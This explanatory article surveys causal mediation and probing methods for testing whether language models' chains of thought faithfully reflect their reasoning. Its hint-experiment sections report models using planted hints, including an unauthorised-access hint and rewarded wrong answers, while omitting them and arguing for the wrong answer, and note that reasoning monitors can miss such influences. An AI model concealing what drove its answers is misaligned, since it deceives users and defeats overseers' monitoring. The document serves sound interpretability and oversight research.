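In this example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the text has the same effect whether or not there is an obstacle. Many systems don't work like that. In the table, the second car brakes if it gets either a signal from the camera or the text "obstacle", and the third brakes only if it gets both. In both cars, the signal and the text always correctly show whether there is an obstacle on the road.

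| How the car brakes | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Either the signal or the text is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both the signal and the text are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) explains such results by distinguishing two measures. The total effect minus the direct effect measures how much of the input's effect depends on the mediator, while the indirect effect measures how much the mediator can produce by itself. The text is sufficient but not necessary for braking in the second car, and necessary but not sufficient in the third. A single figure for the share of the effect that passes through the rationale can't show this difference.

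A share is also misleading when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is −0.30, the total is 0.20, and the size of the indirect effect is 150% of the total. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, warns against ranking an AI agent's steps by such a ratio. In Mahale's toy agent, an early step affects the outcome both directly and through a later step, which usually copies the early one but does the opposite about one time in ten. On those runs the two effects cancel exactly, so the early step has a total effect of zero despite a direct effect of magnitude 0.25.

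### Mediation in chains of thought

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, describe their study as the first, to their knowledge, to use mediation analysis to test whether language models reason faithfully. They tested twelve models on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, school maths problems and questions about causation. GPT-4 wrote an altered version of each question, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune. Each question had its own chain of thought, and the researchers then mixed the two pairs:

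- To measure the indirect effect, they kept the original question and substituted the reasoning for the altered one.
- To measure the direct effect, they substituted the altered question and kept the original reasoning.

Both effects are drops in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the original question and reasoning. These are the results for two large models using their own chains of thought:

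| Task | Model | Original accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | ChatGPT | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| Maths | ChatGPT | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| Maths | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causation | ChatGPT | 58.8% | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causation | GPT-4 | 72.5% | 29.1 | 48.0 |

ChatGPT's maths answers depended almost entirely on the reasoning. GPT-4 often corrected the substituted maths steps, which lowered its indirect effect. That makes GPT-4 harder to mislead, but it also gives someone who edits its reasoning less control over the answer.

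Accuracy is an awkward scale for measuring these effects because a model can't lose accuracy on questions it already gets wrong, so weaker models have less to lose. GPT-4's two effects on the causation task add up to 77.1 points, but its accuracy was only 72.5%, so if both figures cover the same questions, the effects overlap and the total effect must be smaller than their sum. Paul and colleagues also found smaller indirect effects on maths problems with more steps. For Llama 3 70B, the effect fell from 66.9 points with two steps to 37.5 with six. They interpret this as less faithful reasoning, but the model may also have answered fewer of the longer problems correctly to begin with.

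For most of the models, the researchers supplied reasoning written by GPT-4 and called the result a "controlled indirect effect". Pearl's framework has no such quantity, because holding a mediator at a fixed value cannot remove the direct effect. This version measures how a model responds to another model's reasoning rather than its own. On the yes-or-no questions, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 15.3 points with its own reasoning but 2.6 with GPT-4's.

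Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning, but the maths results are mixed. With GPT-4's reasoning, Llama 2 7B Chat had an indirect effect of 1.4 points and a direct effect of 36.7, but the other two models in the same training category had much larger indirect effects than direct ones.

They also developed FRODO, a training method that teaches a small model to change its answer when the reasoning changes. On the yes-or-no questions, FRODO raised the indirect effect to 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 for ordinary training on written reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not evaluate a model's actual internal reasoning.

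#### Hints that work through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, changed a smaller part of the input. They added a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor preferred a particular answer, and measured the probability of that answer. The hinted answer could be right or wrong but differed from the model's own. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with the hint present. They looked at reasoning that did not mention the hint.

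With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma 3 4B on two datasets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint gave the answer away in metadata, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option.

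A larger reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B, had negative indirect effects with the metadata hint, meaning that the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. Another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the reasoning judged to omit the hint may have mentioned it.

### Patching hidden states

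Other researchers treat a network's hidden states, rather than the text, as the mediator. Hidden states are the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on an ordinary input and on an altered one, then repeats the altered run with one hidden state copied from the ordinary run. If copying the state makes the original answer more likely, that state carries part of the alteration's effect.

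Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used this method on explanations written after the answer. They patched each token and layer in turn, which gave one map of the states that mattered for the answer and another for the explanation. Their faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two maps. On commonsense questions, the score was 18 for the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 39 for the instruction-tuned version.

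The result depends on how the researcher alters the input. On a task with two possible answers, adding random noise to the input made the model give both answers similar probabilities, as if the question had become unintelligible. Yeo and colleagues therefore swapped words so that the other answer became correct.

The explanations came after the answers, so they could not have influenced the answers. A high score means that similar internal states contributed to both, as one would expect if they had a common cause, but it doesn't show that the explanation describes those states correctly. An explanation could depend on the same words in the question as the answer did and still misstate their role.

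Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched the hidden states at the reasoning tokens, replacing them with states from a run without reasoning. They measured how much less likely a reference answer became, and compared this drop with the drop from patching the same number of other tokens:

CoT Mediation Index = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

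The index was set to zero when both drops were tiny. Averaged over layers, it was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. The comparison plots cover only 20 prompts per model. A low index doesn't prove that the model bypassed its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that an early layer may already have copied the relevant information to other tokens, where patching the reasoning tokens can no longer remove it. The experiment also adds or removes reasoning without changing the question, so it doesn't measure how much of the question's effect passes through the reasoning.

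A model may also be able to use the same information whether or not that information passes through the rationale. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* reports that a shared set of internal features had similar effects on the answer whether the model wrote reasoning first or answered directly.

### Do the assumptions hold inside a language model?

Estimating direct and indirect effects from a log requires strong assumptions. *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* (Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues, 2017) lists the usual ones. No two of the input, the mediator and the outcome may share an unmeasured cause. The input must also not affect anything that affects both the mediator and the outcome.

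In the car whose screen and brakes both follow a single detector, an obstacle makes braking 51 points more likely. An engineer who applied the standard formulas to a log of obstacles, texts and braking would conclude that all 51 points passed through the text, when none did. The detector violates the last assumption because it responds to the road and affects both the screen and the brakes.

Experiments on language models avoid much of this problem. The researcher chooses the input, so nothing else can influence both the input and the answer. If the chain of thought is complete and the sampling noise is independent, then once the input is fixed, no hidden cause can affect both the text and the answer. A summary of private reasoning doesn't meet this condition. Using a single sentence from the middle of a chain of thought as the mediator is also a problem, because earlier sentences depend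 on the input and can affect both that sentence and the answer.

#### Two worlds at once

The natural direct effect also combines two situations that can't both occur. The obstacle is there, but the text is what it would have been on a clear road. This is a serious problem in studies of people, because measuring the effect would mean testing the same people both with and without the treatment, and "there is no way to rerun history" (Pearl, 2014). Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with pointing this out in 1992, and researchers largely ignored natural effects for the next nine years. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012) shows how to define them without counterfactuals.

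A researcher can run both situations with a language model by having it write its reasoning for one question, pasting that reasoning after another question, and reading off the answer probabilities. Repeating this gives the average effects. The result for a single run still depends on which random choices the researcher carries over, and Mahale reuses the original ones.

The mixed pairs can still be very unnatural. To measure the direct effect of the early step in Mahale's agent, the researcher changes that step and holds the later one fixed. If the later step normally copies the early one 90% of the time, the agent would have produced the resulting combination only about 10% of the time, or 1% if it copies 99% of the time. The more closely a model's reasoning follows its input, the less often the model encounters the combinations the test uses. This may partly explain why GPT-4 tends to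 correct substituted maths steps.

If the text of the reasoning is the mediator, a question's "direct" effect includes any effect that reaches the answer through the hidden states at the reasoning tokens but not through the text itself, even when the assumptions hold. Those states depend on the question as well as on the words. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that they can contain information about the solution to a maths problem that the written reasoning does not fully reflect.

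### Is this a front-door structure?

Pearl's front-door criterion makes it possible to calculate the effect of an input from a log even if something unmeasured influences both the input and the outcome. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, give its three conditions:

1. The mediator blocks every directed path from the input to the outcome.
2. No open path links the input and the mediator through an arrow pointing into the input, as a common cause of the two would.
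3. The input blocks every path between the mediator and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the mediator.

If they hold, the effect of setting the input to x is

P(A = a | do(X = x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_x′ P(a | r, x′) P(x′)

The inner sum gives the outcome's response to each value of the mediator, averaged over the usual inputs x′. The outer sum weights these responses by how often x leads to each value.

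In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov and colleagues have a model write a checklist or other structure and then an answer. They state that the model bases the answer on both the input and the structure, and describe this as "corresponding to a front-door causal structure". But an answer that can depend directly on the input violates the first front-door condition. Wu and Robeva prove that this condition can't be dropped. For any graph with an unblocked direct path, there are probabilities for which the front-door formula gives the wrong total effect. The other two conditions can be relaxed in some graphs.

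The worked example shows how large the error can be. Averaged over road conditions, the car brakes with probability 0.6 when the screen shows "obstacle" and 0.4 when it shows "clear". The formula therefore gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 with an obstacle and 0.42 without one. The difference of 0.16 is only the indirect effect. The true total effect is 0.76, which includes the direct effect that the formula misses.

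The mistaken label does not undermine the experiments in *Breaking the Chain*, because the researchers edited the structures and did not need the formula. When the model uses an external tool, the answer depends only on what the model passes to the tool. The first condition then holds for the tool's input, but not necessarily for the checklist, since the model could still look at the original question while copying the checklist to the tool.

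Some methods for improving answers rely more heavily on the front-door criterion. *Causal Prompting* (2024) uses the chain of thought as a front-door mediator and leaves out any common causes of the reasoning and other variables so that its graph meets the criterion. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that tasks requiring a lot of knowledge often have common causes of the prompt and the reasoning.

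Fulcher and colleagues' "generalized front-door criterion" allows a direct path. It uses the same formula but gives only an indirect effect, which is how much the average outcome would change if the mediator behaved as though the input were absent. For the car in the worked example, braking would fall from 50% to 42% of all occasions if the screen always behaved as it does on a clear road. The change is 8 points rather than 16 because there is an obstacle only half the time. This version suits a model that can read both the question and its own reasoning. But it needs an assumption about two worlds at once, which the original formula does not need and which, as *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) notes, cannot be tested.

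## Rationales that help cause an action but leave out its reason

An input can affect an answer through a rationale that never mentions the input. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Someone has added the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. The model works out the third side correctly, then copies the wrong total into its last step and answers 32. Changing that step would probably change the answer, so the rationale has an effect. But a reader would think the model had added the numbers, when it had copied the total from the prompt.

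### Reasons as causes

Philosophers discussed a similar problem about people long before language models existed. In a 1963 essay on how reasons explain actions, later reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both from Gus. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry goes because he wants the haircut. For Davidson, this "because" is causal, meaning that the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused the trip, and the desire for soda did not.

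The causes in this account are beliefs and desires, not sentences, so it bears on whether a rationale is accurate, not whether the text had an effect. A rationale can help cause an action without giving the reason for it. Suppose Larry tells a friend that he is going for cream soda. The friend wants some too and drives him there, and without the lift Larry would have stayed at home. His stated rationale helped cause the trip, but he didn't go for the soda, even though he wanted some.

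Several philosophers of the time denied that reasons are causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but nobody can signal a turn intentionally without intending to signal. Davidson replied that such logical links hold between descriptions, not between the events themselves. For example, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but the exposure and the burn are still separate events.

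Others objected that causes fall under laws and that no law links reasons to actions, since two people who receive the same threat may react differently. Davidson answered that we can know a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. He thought some law must cover each case, but that it might be neurological or chemical and not refer to reasons. Another objection was that beliefs and desires are states, while causes are events. Davidson replied that the onset of such a state is an event, as when a driver notices a turn coming up.

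Critics also argued that people know their own reasons infallibly and without observation, which is not how people learn about causes. Davidson accepted that people usually need no evidence to know their reasons, but denied that they are always right. In his example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely but mistakenly believe that the kinder motive was the one that led to the act.

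Anyone who rejects Davidson's view needs another way to explain why the haircut was Larry's reason and the soda was not. One answer relies on what the person would have done if the circumstances had been different. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. She would have eaten it if it hadn't been delicious but not if it hadn't been healthy, so she ate it for her health. Defenders of this answer say that these facts about what she would have done depend on her purposes and not on causes.

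Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts that answers like this meet Davidson's challenge, but gives a different argument that reasons cause actions. People often do what they have reason to do, which would be a remarkable coincidence if their reasons had no influence on their actions. This infers a cause from a correlation, and a common cause of the reasons and the actions would also explain the correlation. The dispute makes little difference to testing a rationale, though, because both sides would expect Mary to leave the asparagus if she learned that it was unhealthy, and an experimenter can check that.

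### The right reason by the wrong route

Davidson later found a problem with his own account. In a 1973 essay, he describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. He had a reason to let go, and having it caused his hands to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another example, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot starts a stampede of wild pigs that trample the victim.

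Davidson despaired of spelling out how a reason has to cause an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several later attempts. Some philosophers require an intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, which excludes the climber because he never decided to let go. Others require the movement to be sensitive to relevant information. A climber letting go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope were sticky, while a nervous slip would not adjust. A third proposal requires the desire to keep guiding the movement while it happens. In the pig case, a natural requirement is that events follow the agent's plan, which did not include a stampede.

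A rationale can also cause an action through something other than its meaning. Suppose a car's camera software detects a pedestrian and writes "pedestrian ahead". The text is too long for the planner's memory, so the planner crashes and the emergency brake stops the car. The rationale is informative, and it even names the pedestrian whose presence started the process. It also helped cause the stop, because the shorter text "clear" would have let the car drive on. But "no obstacles ahead" would have stopped the car too, because it is also too long. To discover this, an engineer has to vary what the text claims while keeping its length the same.

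The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes a possible equivalent in language models. A chain of thought could give one reason for an answer while a code hidden in its wording carries a different reason for the same answer. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased a model's reasoning and found no sign of such a code.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Much of the evidence that language models leave out their reasons comes from experiments in which researchers plant a reason. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples. In the biased version, the right answer to every example was in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on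 a suite of tasks. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

Those models wrote out their reasoning when asked, but by 2025 companies were training "reasoning models" that write a long chain of thought before every answer. The AI company Anthropic tested two of them that year, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers added a hint about the answer to a question, checked that the model had used it, and then looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it.

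Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. When the hint involved unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to be brief. Training Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard maths and coding problems raised the rate of mentions at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

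Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued for the wrong answer instead. In one example, the model's reasoning supported the right answer and then abruptly switched to the wrong one, so a careful reader could have noticed that something was missing.

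These rates show that the reasoning often leaves out a factor that changed the answer, but they do not show whether the reasoning itself had any effect. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought, so the hint may have changed the answer directly, with the text added as a justification. Zaman and Srivastava's mediation experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation, at least for small models, because part of the hint's effect passed through reasoning that a judge had classified as not mentioning the hint.

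### When the answer requires the reasoning

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued that such omissions happen when a model doesn't need its chain of thought. When the model does need it, they argued, the text is a reliable source for a monitor, which is a person or program that reads the reasoning to find out what the model is doing and why. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found cases that contradict this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

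They argue that a model may need written reasoning to reach an answer but not to take a particular factor into account. They therefore distinguish four levels of necessity, each including the requirements of the levels before it.

| Level | What the model needs the reasoning for | Example: a patient's age in a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without reasoning |
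| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model first has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then allow for age in one forward pass |
| 2 | Taking the factor into account | Age slightly biases many steps of the reasoning and can't be added separately at the end |
| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row that deal mainly with the factor | The model has to work through what the patient's age implies |

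Bürger and colleagues ran experiments at levels 0, 1 and 2. They say that all earlier failures came from level 0, and they think that Emmons and colleagues, who found almost no failures, very probably tested level 3.m.

#### Counting answers that a factor influenced

The main experiment used hospital records of thyroid patients. Each record listed up to 22 attributes, such as age, sex, medication and laboratory values, and the model had to choose one of ten diagnoses. To test an attribute, the researchers deleted the sentence that contained it and compared how often the model was right. They needed three probabilities of a correct diagnosis:

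- p11, with the attribute in the prompt and with reasoning
- p01, without the attribute but with reasoning
- p10, with the attribute but without reasoning, when the model had to answer immediately

If p11 is at least as large as p01, the share of correct answers that the attribute must have influenced is at least

R = (p11 − p01) / p11

Suppose the model is right in 500 of 1,000 runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 400 of 1,000 runs when it doesn't. Other information can account for at most 400 of the 500 correct answers, so the patient's sex must have contributed to at least 100 of them. R is therefore 100/500, or 20%. Epidemiologists use the same formula and call the result the excess fraction.

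The true share may be much higher. Bürger and colleagues describe a model that always relies on a certain laboratory value and is always right when given that value. Without it, the model still reaches the right diagnosis half the time from other evidence. R is then 50%, although the value influenced every answer.

R also doesn't show which answers the attribute influenced. The model may answer differently on a second run anyway, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of that influence. The researchers therefore draw conclusions about large sets of chains of thought, not individual ones.

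Each case had to pass two filters. The attribute had to raise the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points, and p10 had to be below 0.01. The second filter puts a case at level 1, because if the model almost never gives the right diagnosis when it has to answer immediately, it can't have settled on that diagnosis before it started to write.

#### Results

Another language model read the correct responses and labelled each attribute as not mentioned, only mentioned, or influential. Many chains of thought begin by restating the patient's details, which did not count as giving a reason. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. These attributes were almost never given as reasons in the chains of thought.

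Those percentages are averages over the cases that passed both filters, so they don't describe the model's diagnoses in general. The labels seem reliable. The researchers agreed with about 95% of the thyroid labels they checked by hand, and for each failure they read ten more chains of thought and found no mistakes. They found similar failures for age and sex in a second medical dataset with 48 possible diseases.

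The low value of p10 shows that the model needed to write something before it answered, but sex could still have influenced the answer separately, as at level 1. To test for level 2, the researchers took chains of thought that the model had written without the attribute in the prompt. They forced an answer at 20 points along each one to find where the model's preferred answer stopped changing. At that point they inserted the attribute into the prompt, kept the reasoning and its hidden states as they were, and recomputed only the answer. This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query.

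They also ran a version that fixed only the words and let the model recompute the hidden states with the attribute present. The direct effects were about 8% and 22%. Most of the influence therefore seems to come from changes in what the model writes, even though the text almost never gives either attribute as a reason. This is the clearest evidence so far of reasoning that affects an answer but omits part of what the answer depends on. It comes from only 13 and 14 patient cases, all with the same diagnosis. The result also depends on where the researchers insert the attribute, since the direct effect was close to zero near the beginning and end of the reasoning and higher in between.

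Bürger and colleagues don't know why the omissions happen. The attribute may slightly bias many steps, or the model may reason about it internally without mentioning it. The model may also use the attribute implicitly. For example, normal ranges for some laboratory values may differ between men and women, so a model could use the right range for the patient and write only that a value is high, as a doctor might in their notes.

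The conclusion also depends on the assumption that any factor with more than a small effect is important enough to mention, but a factor might tip many close decisions without being central to any of them. A model could also get a perfect score on the measure by listing every attribute as influential. Because the experiments needed thousands of hours of computing time, they covered only models with up to 31 billion parameters, on tasks where nothing harmful was at stake.

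### Is an incomplete rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint experiments don't distinguish between two faults, incompleteness and unfaithfulness. A chain of thought is bound to be incomplete, because it has to compress a transformer's many parallel computations into a single sequence of text. They call it unfaithful only if it doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

In their own experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test. They then applied other tests to those that had failed. In one, they made Llama 3.2 3B unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. At least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained at least one step that changed the answer when unlearned. The failed chains of thought were therefore often connected to the answer, but leaving out the hint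 is still a flaw.

Their other main argument is that models mention the hint more often if they have more room to do so. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that follow the hint also mentions it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or used black squares to mark an option, the chance hardly rose.

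This is weak evidence that a lack of space caused the omissions, because each response had no more room than before. If a single response has any chance of mentioning the hint, more attempts make at least one mention more likely. For example, if someone who reads one response has a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned, someone who reads 16 independent responses has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Anthropic also found that the chains of thought without a mention were longer, which counts against a simple lack of space as the cause.

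Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a chain of thought is faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. An omission can therefore make it unfaithful. They don't expect the text to match every internal computation, so the disagreement is mainly about which factors are relevant enough that they must be mentioned. A planted hint that changes the answer seems clearly relevant, but a patient's sex is less clearly so if the model used it only to choose the normal range for a blood test.

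In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist defends omissions by comparing models with people. Human decisions also depend on more factors than anyone could list, and we don't usually dismiss an explanation because it leaves some out. That is reasonable when the missing factors are minor, but less so when a student copies an answer from a note and then writes a page of reasoning that never mentions the note. Every sentence on the page might be true, but the teacher reading it would still be wrong about how the student got the answer.

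Zaman and Srivastava are right that when a chain of thought omits a hint, this doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, and Bürger and colleagues' results support this. But calling the omission incompleteness doesn't help a reader find out what was left out. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation has enough detail if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's answer. A chain of thought that argues for the hinted option passes that test, but it gives the observer no reason to expect a different answer if the hint is removed from the prompt. A hospital that wanted to know whether patients' sex affected a model's diagnoses could likewise read thousands of its chains of thought and find almost no sign of it. The effect would show if the hospital deleted the sentence stating the patient's sex from each record and ran the model again.

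## Information a network holds and information it uses

The hospital could also record the model's hidden states, or activations, for thousands of patients and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each patient's sex from them. The probe would probably be very accurate, because each record states the patient's sex and the model processes every word of it. That accuracy would show that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects the diagnosis.

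Most probes are linear. If h is the list of numbers in a hidden state, the probe computes

w · h + b

and outputs one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and moving a state in that direction raises the score. A probe's accuracy indicates how much usable information the state holds for a simple reader. It doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with the state.

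A probe may be picking up something other than the property it was trained to predict. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, which may do well only because the hidden states encode which word is present.

A network can also hold information that does not determine its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports one set of trials in which the model output a wrong value. A probe recovered the correct value in 73.9% of them, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

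Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in images and found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could read from its hidden states and what affected its answer. The network divides an image into patches and computes hidden states for each patch and for a summary token, which gives the answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in that patch's state from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but moving an object's state from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. They suggest that the summary token's answer is already fixed by the last layers, so the count in the patches comes too late to affect it.

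### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the hidden states and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. The method has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property.
2. Remove the direction it uses. If w has length 1, the new state is h′ = h − (w · h)w, so w · h′ is zero and the probe has nothing left to read. Then train a new probe and remove its direction too, until no linear probe does much better than always guessing the most common label.
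3. Run the rest of the network on the altered states and measure how much worse it does its task.
4. Remove the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much damage, there is no evidence that the network uses the property.
5. Add the correct labels back to the altered states and retrain the layers that follow. If performance doesn't recover, the removal probably destroyed other information too.

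They applied this to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before they removed any information.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
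| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085). This correlation is weak evidence, because there were only six properties and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a network can hold information it doesn't use.

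This result is limited because Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer, and BERT may have used them in earlier layers. When they hid the word, so that BERT had to guess it from context, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can detect, and the directions it removes may carry other properties correlated with the target.

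### More precise removal

In the table, removing random directions was almost as destructive as removing the grammatical relations themselves, because the repeated removals take out so many directions that little other information is left. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the original method with two more precise ones. Mean Projection needs no trained probe. For each label, it takes the average hidden state of words with that label, subtracts the average of all other words, and removes the resulting direction. It removes 41 directions for grammatical relations, compared with 779 for the original method. LEACE takes more computation, but it is proven to remove all linear information about the property.

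The figures below are BERT's accuracy after each removal, followed by its accuracy after removing equally many random directions.

| Property | Original method | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

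With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage. The conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations still holds, but the estimated loss falls from about 85 points to 15 or 7. Most of the original loss probably occurred because the original method also destroyed other information.

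Removing information precisely can still fail to reveal that a network uses it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover the nesting depth, but removing this information had no effect on accuracy. Blocking the network's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1 point. However, other interventions suggested that the removed directions help steer that attention. This may be another case of overdetermination, like the car that brakes for either a signal or a text.

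A probe can also combine features that the model uses with features it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B into thousands of features. Only 12 of the 100 features the probe weighted most were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answers. Over five repeats, removing features on both lists changed the model's true-or-false answer in 10.5% of cases on average. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed it in 5.9% of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1.0%.

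### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasoning, a probe might be able to read that answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this with five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

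The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the colon. They averaged the states that later led to "yes", averaged those that later led to "no", and used the difference as their probe:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages over the five models are:

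| Task | Probe's AUC | Change in accuracy from writing reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logic | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

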